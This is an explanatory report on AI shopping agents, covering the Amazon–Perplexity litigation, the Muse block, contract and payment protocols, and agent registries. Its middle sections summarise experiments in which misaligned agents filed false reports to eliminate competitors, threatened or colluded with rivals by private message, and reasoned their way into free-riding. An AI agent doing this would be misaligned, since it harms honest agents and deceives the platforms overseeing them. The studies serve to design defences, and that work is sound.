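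Amazon's evidence of harm also failed to persuade the panel. Amazon said the Assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product, but the judges found this threat to Amazon's reputation too abstract. Amazon's expert described several security risks, but only one involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's. Another platform might do better with proof that an agent had exposed its customers' data or overloaded its servers.

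The panel judged only how likely Amazon was to succeed on the evidence so far. It left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself gained access. It did not consider whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, and it said it was not creating a legal regime for AI agents. Because it found no access by Perplexity, it did not decide whether a customer's permission is enough when the platform objects, the question on which Judge Chesney had ruled. It also did not resolve the companies' dispute over whether Perplexity knowingly changed the Assistant's user-agent string after Amazon first managed to block it. In a footnote, the panel added that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms of service its users accept.

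That footnote matters for anyone who uses an agent. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the ruling but thought Perplexity might not be "out of the woods just yet". Eric Goldman, who runs the blog that published the article, added a comment asking where the decision leaves Perplexity's users. If they are the ones who enter the store, Amazon may be able to sue them.

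Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the case went back to Judge Chesney's court.

### Why it matters where the agent runs

Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and relied on contract law rather than hacking law. The accusation could be serious for Perplexity because the panel had adopted, as the clearest account of the technology, a passage from the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed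 in Perplexity's support. The passage ends with the claim that Perplexity's servers never directly access Amazon's. If that is untrue of some version of Comet, the panel's reasoning does not protect that version.

At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that a claim about what Perplexity's own employees had done might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). That would fit the Ninth Circuit's logic, since an employee who opens Amazon's site to test or adjust an agent is acting for Perplexity, with no customer involved. On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported that the judge had cut some of Amazon's claims and allowed those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to go ahead, though Amazon still has to prove them.

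Whether the user is on a laptop or a phone could decide the case. On a laptop, Comet loads Amazon's pages on the user's own machine. A developer can also run the browser on its own servers and show the user only the results, which suits a phone with limited power and battery. If the Assistant works that way on iPhones and iPads, Perplexity's computers send the requests to Amazon, and it is much harder to argue that only the user accessed Amazon's site.

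Goldman pointed to a similar case from 2007, in which Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers quickly buy scarce seats. The facts remain unclear, but as Goldman understands them, the brokers ran the software themselves, while RMG relayed their requests through its own network addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. He suspects that a provider of AI agents also becomes legally responsible once it does enough of the work, though that threshold is "undefined and currently invisible".

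Where an agent runs also affects how easily a platform can block it. An agent in a developer's data centre may send thousands of customers' requests from the same group of addresses, a pattern platforms can look for. An agent on a laptop sends its requests over the customer's home connection, mixed in with the customer's own clicks. A developer that expects trouble from platforms therefore has two reasons to put its agent on the user's device, where it is harder to detect and harder to sue over. The drawback is that an agent on a laptop stops working when the user closes the laptop.

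Whether a developer has broken the law depends little on how well its agent behaves. Two agents could buy the same jacket through the same account and pass the same private details to their developers, yet only one developer might have broken the law.

### Amazon's block on Muse

Amazon was soon in a dispute with a much larger company, Meta, which launched Muse on 8 September 2026. Muse is a personal agent that can send emails, make bookings and shop. Amazon asked Meta to leave Amazon's store out of the service, but Meta declined. Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September, as *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) first reported. Customers who sent the agent to Amazon saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke the conditions they had agreed to.

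Amazon complained that Meta had never told it Muse would visit the store, that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already denied part of this when it launched the service. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* quotes Meta's claim that passwords go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that Meta also says Muse runs inside a secure virtual machine, asks the user to confirm sensitive actions, and has a second agent, Sentinel, approve anything it sends online.

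A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on a real one. If Muse's virtual machine runs on Meta's servers, as is usual for services of this kind, Muse's requests to Amazon come from Meta's computers, and the August ruling would protect Meta much less than it protected Perplexity. Amazon has declined to comment on whether it will sue.

The block shows that a platform can sometimes recognise an agent that doesn't identify itself. It is weak evidence that blocking will last, because Amazon also identified Comet at first and then failed to keep it out. Amazon also told customers in its notice that the agent's visit broke an agreement they had made themselves, which was Amazon's strongest legal argument after August.

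### Security, consent and advertising

Amazon presents its position as ordinary business courtesy. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that food delivery apps work with restaurants that have agreed to take part, and that online travel agencies do the same with airlines. An agent with a customer's password can also do real damage if it makes a mistake or a malicious web page misleads it, and the customer will probably complain to the shop. eBay says its rules let it apply "appropriate safeguards and usage limits". The need for such limits is a good argument for having agents identify themselves, since a site that cannot tell agents from people cannot limit how often agents visit without limiting everyone. Identification would help a small shop whose website fails when 10,000 agents check its stock at once. Trade groups for retailers, airlines and news publishers also filed briefs in Amazon's case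 against Perplexity.

Perplexity says that users have a "right to choose their own AI", and it had earlier complained about the "pervasive advertising" that Amazon shows them (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The complaint has some force. PPC Land notes that the Assistant does not display the sponsored products that earn Amazon money when people browse for themselves. Amazon also told Business Insider that outside agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, which it says harms customers by showing them products that ignore their shopping history. The same personalisation presumably helps Amazon to sell. In its appeal, Perplexity argued that Amazon's reading of the law would let platforms use criminal statutes to block competing technology (PPC Land, *Perplexity fights back*, 2026).

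Amazon is a competitor. It offers Alexa for Shopping and Buy for Me, which orders goods from other merchants' websites for people using Amazon's app. According to Digital Trends, Amazon says Buy for Me identifies itself and lets brands opt out. Morton describes small businesses that objected to the service because it used their product data without their consent. Amazon seems to expect outside developers to ask permission before their agents enter its store, while merchants who don't want Amazon's agent have to find out about it and opt out.

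Amazon has both security and commercial reasons to block agents, and it would have the same security concerns if it sold no advertising. Its terms let it exclude an agent without giving a reason, so an outsider cannot tell whether it blocked a particular agent for security or to protect its advertising or its own products.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed a joint brief against Amazon's reading of computer-crime law, mainly because of its effects beyond shopping. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) summarises their argument that this reading would chill journalism and research in the public interest. A reporter might ask volunteers to run a tool that records the prices Amazon shows them, to see whether it charges some people more than others. If a platform's objection were enough to make the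 tool's access unlawful, the platform could use the law against an investigation of its own conduct.

That objection applies mainly to criminal law, but a milder version applies to contract terms, since a person could hardly check every website's rules before sending an agent there. Goldman sees no easy answer. He accepts that server owners need legal backing against hostile visitors, but expects them to claim more of it than they need.

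A more practical problem is that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, which gives Amazon the information it needs to block them. TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* reports that Amazon does not let any outside agent into its store. Suppose access to the store is worth 1,000 a month to a developer. A developer whose agent identifies itself earns nothing there, while one whose agent hides for three months before Amazon recognises it earns 3,000 and is then no worse off than if the agent had identified itself from the start. Blocking adds nothing to the sanction s for concealment, because Amazon blocks honest agents too. Any deterrent has to come from elsewhere, such as a lawsuit against the developer or the closure of customers' accounts.

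A platform that admitted identified agents could punish misbehaviour by revoking their access. eBay's arrangements with OpenAI and Google work somewhat like this, since either company could lose its permission, but they also leave eBay free to favour some companies over others. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that the company expects to work with outside agents over time, though on its own terms. Some proposals would limit large platforms' choice of agents by requiring them to admit registered ones.

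## How can a shared platform make agents keep rules towards one another?

If a marketplace admits the firm's selling agent along with hundreds of others, it still has to stop them from deceiving and sabotaging each other. It can't watch every deal closely, so it will probably rely partly on agents to report each other, much as social networks rely on their users. In the most detailed experiment on this so far, misaligned agents used the reporting system to remove honest competitors, though the platform could limit the damage by tracking who reported falsely. Existing terms for dealings between agents mostly only record what the agents agreed or settle who is responsible for them.

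### Contracts, payments and proof

When a person buys a jacket online, emails and saved pages usually show what the seller promised. Two agents can close a deal in a second and leave no such record. In June 2026 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that resolves commercial disputes outside the courts, launched the Legal Context Protocol to fill this gap, together with the blockchain company Integra Ledger. Google, IBM and the retailer Wayfair are among the founding contributors. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes how a purchase would work:

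1. The seller publishes its legal terms where agents can find them.
2. Before paying, the buyer's agent downloads the terms and computes their hash, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the document. It compares this with the hash the seller quoted.
3. If the agent goes ahead, the hash goes into the payment record and each side keeps a copy of the terms.
4. In a dispute, either side can recompute the hash from its copy to prove which terms applied.

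Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* requires only that a seller put a file at a fixed address on its website with a single link to its terms. The seller can also add the hash and require a signature. In a Legal Context Protocol example, the signature prevents the seller from claiming different terms later and the buyer from denying that it agreed.

The protocol sets no rule about what the terms contain, so a seller could comply in full with terms that accept no responsibility for leaks. The hash also covers only the terms document. If the listing promises "fully waterproof" but the terms don't, the hash is no evidence of that promise. The American Arbitration Association acknowledges that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable", and its *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* adds that the protocol does not solve model mistakes or doubts about whether an agent had authority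 to act.

Sellers can also name a form of recourse, such as arbitration, escrow or a reputation system, but Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* leaves the choice to them. Arbitration is the most powerful of these. According to the Legal Context Protocol site, courts in more than 170 countries can enforce an AAA award under the New York Convention, an international treaty. Enforceability could matter a great deal in a dispute over 10,000 jackets, but arbitration over one jacket would probably cost more than the jacket. For small, frequent deals, *Level 4* suggests that trusted software compare what the seller promised with what it delivered, around the time of payment. Someone would still have to build software that can check details such as whether a jacket is waterproof.

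The payment protocols cover other parts of the transaction. According to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*, x402 lets machines make payments, AP2 and Verifiable Intent record the user's instructions and approvals, and x401 lets a website ask for proof of who authorised an agent. These protocols can help a shopper whose agent spends 900 instead of 90, or a merchant whose customer denies having ordered anything. They don't require the selling agent to describe the jacket accurately, so a payment can be valid even if the description was false.

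A draft proposal for an Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol, posted with the internet standards body IETF (2026), would attach an agreement to arbitrate to each AP2 purchase. Software would automatically settle disputes about cryptographic evidence, while disputes about meaning would go to arbitration. These would presumably include a dispute over whether "fully waterproof" was true. An earlier draft for an Agentic Dispute Protocol, also posted with the IETF (2025), expired in April 2026.

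### Moltbook's rules for its agents

Moltbook, launched in January 2026, is a forum like Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch. According to Hindustan Times' *What Is Moltbook?*, its founder, Matt Schlicht, handed moderation to his own AI assistant, which deleted spam and enforced the rules without him. Agents also criticised each other. *MoltNet* (2026) studied their reactions to a flood of automated posts that "minted" tokens under a protocol called mbc-20. Among 60 communities that discussed these posts without being overrun by them, 30 complained, one of them about "zero actual conversations". Such complaints have no effect on the spammer unless someone who can remove posts acts on them.

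Meta bought Moltbook in March (Fortune, 2026), and within days the forum replaced its five short rules with a detailed legal document. Financial Express' *How Meta's new terms of service for Moltbook* quotes the clause that makes users "solely responsible" for whatever their agents do or fail to do. According to Metro Libre's *Moltbook actualiza sus condiciones para responsabilizar a los usuarios*, users are responsible regardless of how much control they have over the agent, and Moltbook can suspend users who break its policies without owing them anything.

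This clause has a practical justification. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* cites reporting that people explicitly directed much of what their agents posted, so it would be odd to let them blame the agents. The clause also identifies someone with assets, which an agent lacks. But it mainly protects Moltbook. It gives a user no claim against another user whose agent cheated theirs, and Moltbook must still find out which agents are misbehaving.

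### Letting agents report each other

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested whether the agents themselves could make one another keep rules. They built three simulated environments and gave the agents in each a set of norms adapted from real policies.

| Environment | What agents do | What they earn | Source of the norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Write posts that advertise a product | Votes from 64 simulated users | Meta's advertising rules |
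| Chatbots | Answer the same request as a randomly chosen rival | A win if more of 5 simulated users prefer their answer | OpenAI's usage policies and terms |
| Fishing | Take up to 100 fish a round from a shared lake | The fish they catch | A United Nations code for responsible fisheries |

For example, the norms forbade deceptive product claims and required fishers to keep stocks healthy. The lake starts with 3,000 fish, and those left after a harvest partly replenish the stock. If 20 agents each take 100 fish, 1,000 remain, and the stock then grows to 1,200. A second harvest of that size would take all the fish and end everyone's income.

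Each run lasted 15 rounds. Agents could report others, giving a reason, and a removed agent earned nothing from then on. In the condition g > p × s, reports raise p, the chance of detection, and removal sets s, the sanction, at everything the agent would have earned in the remaining rounds. The sanction therefore shrinks as the run goes on, from heavy in round 2 to almost nothing in round 14.

Half the agents were misaligned, which here means disposed to ignore the norms. In some runs, Ye and Steinhardt produced these agents by training a language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on bad advice and insecure computer code, which earlier research had found makes models misbehave on unrelated tasks too. They produced the other half by training the same model on good advice and secure code. In separate runs, they instead created the misaligned agents with prompts telling them to win at all costs and, in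 two stronger versions, to get rivals removed.

### False reports as a weapon

At first the platform removed every agent that anyone reported. Under this rule, which Ye and Steinhardt call Naive, the misaligned agents in the social media and chatbot environments filed false reports against competitors, though nobody had trained them to. The platform removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. One marketing agent wrote in its reasoning that it would report a rival because "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few agents also used private messages to threaten others with reports or to recruit allies against a third agent.

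The gain from each false report can be tiny. If 16 marketing agents share 64 votes, each gets 4 on average, and removing one raises that to about 4.3 for the other 15. But under the Naive rule an agent loses nothing by filing a false report, so even a tiny gain makes it worthwhile.

In the fishing environment, the misaligned agents' reports were mostly accurate. This makes sense because an agent that overfishes takes fish its neighbours could have caught, so the neighbours gain most by reporting the real offenders. Agents merely told to win at all costs were less selective, and reported so many others that the fishery runs collapsed within three rounds.

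The chatbot result calls for some caution because the instructions may have suggested the abuse by pairing rank with reporting. The agents had rarely reported anyone in trial runs, so Ye and Steinhardt told them to think about their place on the leaderboard and whether their last opponent deserved a report. However, the well-behaved agents received the same instruction and filed far fewer false reports. The pattern also appeared when the experiment was repeated with a different model, GPT-OSS-120B. Adding more agents or showing them more of their rivals' posts made little difference to the rate of false reports.

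### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt then compared Naive with four alternatives. Under Checked, a small language model reviews the accused agent's last three rounds of activity and the reporter's reason, and the platform removes the agent only if the model finds a clear violation. This filters out many false reports, but a reporter whose report is rejected can file another in the next round. The platform also has to run a review for every report.

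Backfire adds a penalty, removing the reporter whenever the review rejects a report. That deters abuse, but it punishes an honest mistake as harshly as repeated lying.

RepVote keeps a record instead. Each agent has a reputation between 0 and 1, which the platform computes from the reports it has checked:

reputation = (α + v) / (α + β + v + f)

Here v is the number of the agent's reports that proved valid and f the number that proved false. The constants α = 2 and β = 1 act as a starting record of two valid reports and one false one, so a newcomer's reputation starts at 2/3. When an agent reports another, the platform adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused. It reviews the accused only when that score reaches 2/3, so reputation affects which reports get a review but doesn't decide guilt. After the review, the platform updates the reputations of everyone who contributed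 and resets the score. A newcomer can trigger a review alone, but an agent with a poor record needs other agents to report the accused too.

An agent can exploit RepVote by mixing true reports with false ones. If slightly fewer than a third of its reports are false, its reputation stays above 2/3 indefinitely. EscRepVote prevents this by making each false report count for more than the last:

reputation = (α + v) / (α + β + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

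With k = 3, EscRepVote adds 3 to the denominator for the first false report, 6 for the second and 9 for the third. An agent with two valid and two false reports has a reputation of (2 + 2) / (3 + 2 + 2) = 4/7, or about 0.57, under RepVote and (2 + 2) / (3 + 2 + 3 + 6) = 4/14, or about 0.29, under EscRepVote. Two agents with this record could together trigger a review under RepVote, but EscRepVote would require three.

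| Valid reports | False reports | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.21 |

After f false reports, an agent needs 2f valid reports to get back to 2/3 under RepVote and 3f(f + 1) under EscRepVote. Ten false reports therefore require 20 valid ones under RepVote and 330 under EscRepVote. An agent that files 300 reports in total can include about 100 false ones under RepVote without falling below 2/3, but only 9 under EscRepVote. A fixed penalty of 3 for every false report would not work as well, because an agent could keep its standing as long as fewer than one report in seven was false.

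### Which rule removed the right agents

To score each rule, Ye and Steinhardt tracked the share of violators and the share of compliant agents it removed. They plotted the first share against the second, measured the area under the curve, and divided it by the area that random removal would give. A score of 1 means the rule did no better than random removal, and a higher score means it singled out violators better.

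| Environment and type of bad agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, trained on bad data | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Social media, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Social media, told to remove rivals | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Social media, told to report rivals | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
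| Chatbots, trained on bad data | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, told to remove rivals | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to report rivals | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing, trained on bad data | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishing, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
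| Fishing, told to remove rivals | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing, told to report rivals | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and third in the other, and it never scored below 1.77. Backfire came first in five settings to EscRepVote's four, but all five involved agents instructed to get rivals removed. Such agents file so many false reports that they are soon removed themselves. Against the subtler agents in the chatbot environment, Backfire scored 0.72, the worst result of all, because it also removed honest agents whose reports were mistaken or wrongly rejected. A platform that does not know what kind of abuse to expect has good reason to prefer EscRepVote.

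The exact ranking in any one setting is less certain. When Ye and Steinhardt tested other values of k, they ran the simulation four times per setting instead of eight. In the runs that kept k at 3, EscRepVote scored 3.40 against the trained agents on social media, compared with 2.76 in the main results. That difference is larger than its lead over RepVote in the same setting. The overall pattern is more convincing, since EscRepVote beat RepVote in 10 of 12 settings. It also cost less than Checked in eight, though its reviews cost 71 per cent more than Checked's against marketing agents told to report their rivals.

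### What a real platform would add

Four of the five rules depend on an automated judge, and the judge in these simulations was weak. Ye and Steinhardt chose a model with only 0.6 billion parameters because they expected a large one to cost too much at scale. It received the norms, the accused agent's recent actions and the reporter's reason, but not the facts about the product. It might flag a charger that makes gadgets "last forever", but it had little basis for judging whether a jacket has a waterproof lining. A better judge would help every rule that uses one, and it might narrow EscRepVote's advantage over Checked because it would accept fewer false reports. An operator could also write posts or reports designed to fool the judge, which the experiment did not test.

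The researchers used another language model to label which agents had actually broken the norms. It agreed with a more expensive judge on 81 to 89 per cent of agents, and its errors were more often missed violations than false positives. That is accurate enough to compare the rules with each other, but a merchant would want a lower error rate before a platform closed the merchant's shop. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's automated moderation has deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that the people affected can often appeal only to AI.

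EscRepVote also has a problem that 15 rounds are too short to reveal. Its penalties keep growing, so an agent that makes mistakes at any steady rate eventually loses its influence, even if it is honest. Suppose 5 per cent of an honest agent's reports fail, perhaps because the judge wrongly rejects them. Its reputation would be 0.68 after 100 reports, just above the starting level, and 0.20 after 1,000. The most active honest reporters would therefore lose influence first. The platform could stop counting failures after a few months, but this would also remove the penalties for old lies.

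No new agents could join, so a removed agent could not return under a new name with its reputation reset to 2/3. Ye and Steinhardt also divided agents into good and bad, but most real operators are probably in between, exaggerating a listing when sales are slow. For them, the threat of removal matters more than removal itself. The scores measure only which agents the platform removed, not whether the others behaved better as a result.

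### Making agents pay to punish

In Ye and Steinhardt's experiment, reporting was free and the platform carried out the punishment. Other researchers have tested what happens when agents must give something up to punish others. Economists have long used public goods games to study this in people. In these games, each player decides how much to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. People tend to contribute more once they can pay to fine those who contribute little.

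Language models often respond differently. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), paid punishment had the reverse of its usual effect. Only Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B kept their contributions unchanged, and they were also the only models that never paid to punish anyone. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found almost no link between how much punishment an agent received in one round and how much it dealt out in the next. The absence of revenge is welcome, but it may also mean that the agents take little notice of being punished. An earlier experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, summarised in Ng and Shen's *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), also allowed paid sanctions. Traditional language models contributed 69 to 94 per cent, while models trained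 to reason step by step contributed only 27 to 63 per cent and often reasoned their way into free-riding.

Agents do not seem inclined to invent this kind of punishment either. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed and chose their own rules in 30 runs. They proposed many penalties, all for an overseer or the simulation itself to impose. No group suggested that an agent pay to punish another.

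Ng and Shen compared several approaches in one market. Eighteen agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, each produced one good and needed two others, which they could get only by barter. An agent could "defect" by taking the other side's goods without handing over its own. The researchers told every agent to care only about its own gains. They added programmed cheats in stages, bringing the total to 4 after 50 rounds, 8 after 100 and 16 after 150, and measured how much the original agents earned.

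| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50, no cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mediator carries out the trade | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Agents cut ties with cheats | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator warns, fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
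| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Complaints and paid punishment did much worse than messages alone. Filing a complaint cost 1. A successful complaint earned the victim 3 in compensation, while a false one brought a further fine of 2. If the filing fee is never refunded, a complainant gains 2 by winning and loses 3 by losing, so it should complain whenever its chance of winning exceeds 60 per cent. The adjudicator checked complaints against a public record of trades, so genuine victims should nearly always have won. Yet Ng and Shen report that the fee and the risk of a fine deterred agents from complaining, and that cheats rarely faced a complaint.

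That explanation does not fully account for the result. If agents hardly used the complaints system, their market should have done about as well as one without it, but it earned 35 per cent less in the first 50 rounds, before the researchers had added any cheats. Mentioning complaints and fines may have made the agents warier of trading. The difference may also be due to chance, because Ng and Shen ran each version only once, so the results are weak evidence that complaints harm a market. They do suggest that a platform shouldn't assume agents will use a complaints system just because doing so would benefit them.

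Taken with Ye and Steinhardt's results, this makes it hard for platforms to decide whether to charge for reports, because free reporting encourages abuse and a fee may deter genuine victims. EscRepVote is a reasonable compromise because it charges nothing in advance and reduces a reporter's influence only after a report fails a review.

Reputation can also work without formal reports if agents tell each other how others behaved, but this depends heavily on the model. In one set of runs in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents that could gossip cooperated 97 per cent of the time on GPT-4o Mini and 25 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Both models were old by late 2026. A platform open to every developer's agents would have a mixture of models, so it could not rely on gossip to make every agent cooperate.

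### Preventing the breach instead

In Ng and Shen's market, the most successful mediator let two agents hand it their trade and delivered both sides' goods, which prevented cheating without punishing anyone. Agents used it for 58 per cent of trades, and the original agents' earnings rose even as more cheats arrived. The researchers then replaced the programmed cheats with agents running on DeepSeek-V3 and improved those agents' instructions six times. The strongest version cut earnings by 13.3 per cent. It wasted honest agents' time with bait offers and made claims they could not check, such as that a trusted partner was saving its best prices for someone else.

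The market with contracts, which were meant to secure delivery, completed fewer than a quarter as many trades as the market with only messages. Agents rejected or ignored many of the contracts they received and breached 21 per cent of those that came due. Honest agents gained little from the extra steps, since they would have delivered anyway. This is a mild warning for schemes like the Legal Context Protocol, though reading a seller's standard terms takes an agent much less effort than negotiating a contract for every trade.

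A marketplace could copy the mediator by holding a buyer's payment until the parcel arrives, which would stop a seller from taking the money and sending nothing. But the goods in the simulation were interchangeable units, and a mediator could confirm delivery by counting them. On a marketplace, confirming that a jacket arrived doesn't show whether it leaks, so the platform still needs someone to find and report false claims about quality. That makes reputation and removal hard to avoid.

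Those sanctions apply to an account, so they fail if the platform cannot tell who is using it. Four days after Moltbook's launch, journalists reported that a badly configured database let anyone take an agent's access key and post in its name. On a platform with reputations, a thief could use a trusted agent's key to file false reports and leave the key's owner with the damaged record. Moltbook reset the keys at the time. According to a post quoted on the blog mjtsai (2026), the platform cancelled them all again after Meta took over, and required human verification before issuing new ones.

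## Who would run a register of AI agents, and what would it prove?

A marketplace that removes a dishonest selling agent needs to recognise the operator if it returns, and a cheated shopper needs to know whom to pursue for a refund. A register of agents could help with both. Engineers, legal scholars and the Estonian government have all proposed schemes, which differ in who would keep the records and how an agent would prove that an entry is its own. Most would show a counterparty who is responsible for an agent but not how the agent behaves, and the design that is hardest to fake does not require anyone to be responsible.

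### What a signed request proves

The user-agent string is the weakest identification, because an agent can put any name in it. Even an honest agent may use a browser's name, as Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. One built on Chromium, the open-source software behind Google Chrome, may call itself Chromium so that pages display properly. A browser-like string such as Comet's is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of deceit. Network addresses also have problems, because operators often rent them from a cloud company, and a block of their own is expensive and may come with a previous owner's bad reputation.

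Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google want agents to sign their requests. Their draft is part of Web Bot Auth, an IETF project. Each operator creates a private key, which it keeps secret and uses to sign, and a linked public key, which anyone can use to check the signature.

Suppose a company called ShopBot runs the shopper's agent. A single request would work like this:

1. ShopBot publishes its public key at a fixed address on its own website.
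2. The shopper asks for a waterproof jacket, and the agent prepares a request for the marketplace's search page.
3. The agent signs the marketplace's host name together with the time, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the key. It should also include a random number that it uses only once.
4. It sends the request with the signature and the address of the public key.
5. The marketplace fetches the key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the marketplace decides whether to show the page. If there is no signature, it can refuse the request and ask for one.

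The marketplace now knows that someone with ShopBot's private key recently signed a request to it. It doesn't know who the shopper is or whether the shopper agreed to buy anything. A signature that covers only the host name doesn't show which page the agent asked for, and a thief who copied it could attach it to a different request until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. The random number gives further protection if the marketplace checks that it hasn't been used before.

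When the jacket firm's agent posts a listing, its signature need not cover the words "fully waterproof", so the signature may not prove later who wrote them. An agent can sign more of its request, though, and a website can ask it to.

Meunier and Major forbid keys that belong to one human, to protect privacy, so ShopBot would sign with the same key for many customers. If one customer's agent misbehaves, the marketplace can't identify the customer from the signature and has to use customer accounts instead. ShopBot could also publish a description of itself using standard fields from another draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), but the description would consist of ShopBot's own claims.

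The charter of the IETF's Web Bot Auth group excludes identifying end users, tracking reputations, and distinguishing unsigned bots from people. It also excludes interfaces between agents, so the group's standards wouldn't cover a buying agent that haggles directly with a selling agent. The group planned to submit its main standards for approval in April 2026, but Meunier and Major were still revising their proposal in June.

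A website doesn't always need to know who is visiting. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way to separate wanted from unwanted requests and limit their rate without tying a request to a particular sender. This would help the small shop that agents overload with stock checks, but it wouldn't help a shopper find out who lied about a jacket.

### Proof of permission and proof of hardware

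To prove that the shopper sent it, the agent needs a credential in which the shopper delegates a task, such as spending up to 150 on one jacket before Friday. ShopBot's signature does not prove this. According to Biometric Update, the x401 protocol can check who authorised an agent, as well as a person's age, membership of an organisation or authority to sign for it. Its developer, Proof, plans to submit it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards.

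Blycha, Myint and colleagues argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not whether someone validly granted it or who is legally responsible. For example, a junior employee of the jacket firm might give the firm's agent the power to sign a supply contract worth 100,000. The agent's credential may be genuine even though the employee had no right to commit the firm.

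*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes tying an agent's identity to a physical device. Many computers contain a security chip with a secret key that, by design, nobody can extract or copy. The agent would prove that it has access to such a chip, and the register would accept each chip only once. An operator who wanted 1,000 identities at the highest level would have to buy 1,000 chips.

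A register of agents would close a gap in reporting systems like EscRepVote, whose penalties grow with each false report from the same agent. An operator who can freely create new identities could file one false report from each and never face more than the first penalty.

| Drake's tier | What holds the key | Resistance to multiple identities |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | Security chip in a computer | Highest |
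| Portable | Smart card or USB security key | High |
| Enclave | Protected area of a processor | Medium |
| Virtual | Simulated chip in a virtual machine | Medium, but none against whoever controls the host machine |
| Declared | Ordinary software | Lowest |

Cloud computing weakens the scheme. An agent in a data centre would often qualify only for the virtual or declared tier, and the company that runs the data centre could create as many simulated chips as it liked. The chip also identifies a device rather than the model running on it, so an operator could presumably replace a well-behaved model with a badly behaved one and keep the same identity.

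A bigger problem for a cheated shopper is that Drake's system allows for human operators but doesn't require them, so an agent could reach the highest tier even if no person or firm had accepted responsibility for it. Drake calls the register "a birth certificate office, not a police department" and leaves reputation, certification and punishment to others.

### Who would keep the records

Web Bot Auth needs no central register, because each operator publishes its own keys and each website decides which to trust. Meunier and Major mention a shared public list as an option but note that someone would have to control who gets onto it.

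Drake copies the three-level structure of the domain name system. At the top, a new authority would accredit the other bodies, decide which chip makers to trust and settle disputes, much as the non-profit ICANN oversees domain names. Below it, registry operators would keep the databases and check that nobody had used the same device twice. Registrars would deal with customers, checking their hardware, enrolling their agents and selling them memorable names. They would compete for business, which gives them some reason to be lax, so the reliability of their checks would depend heavily on how strictly the authority supervised them.

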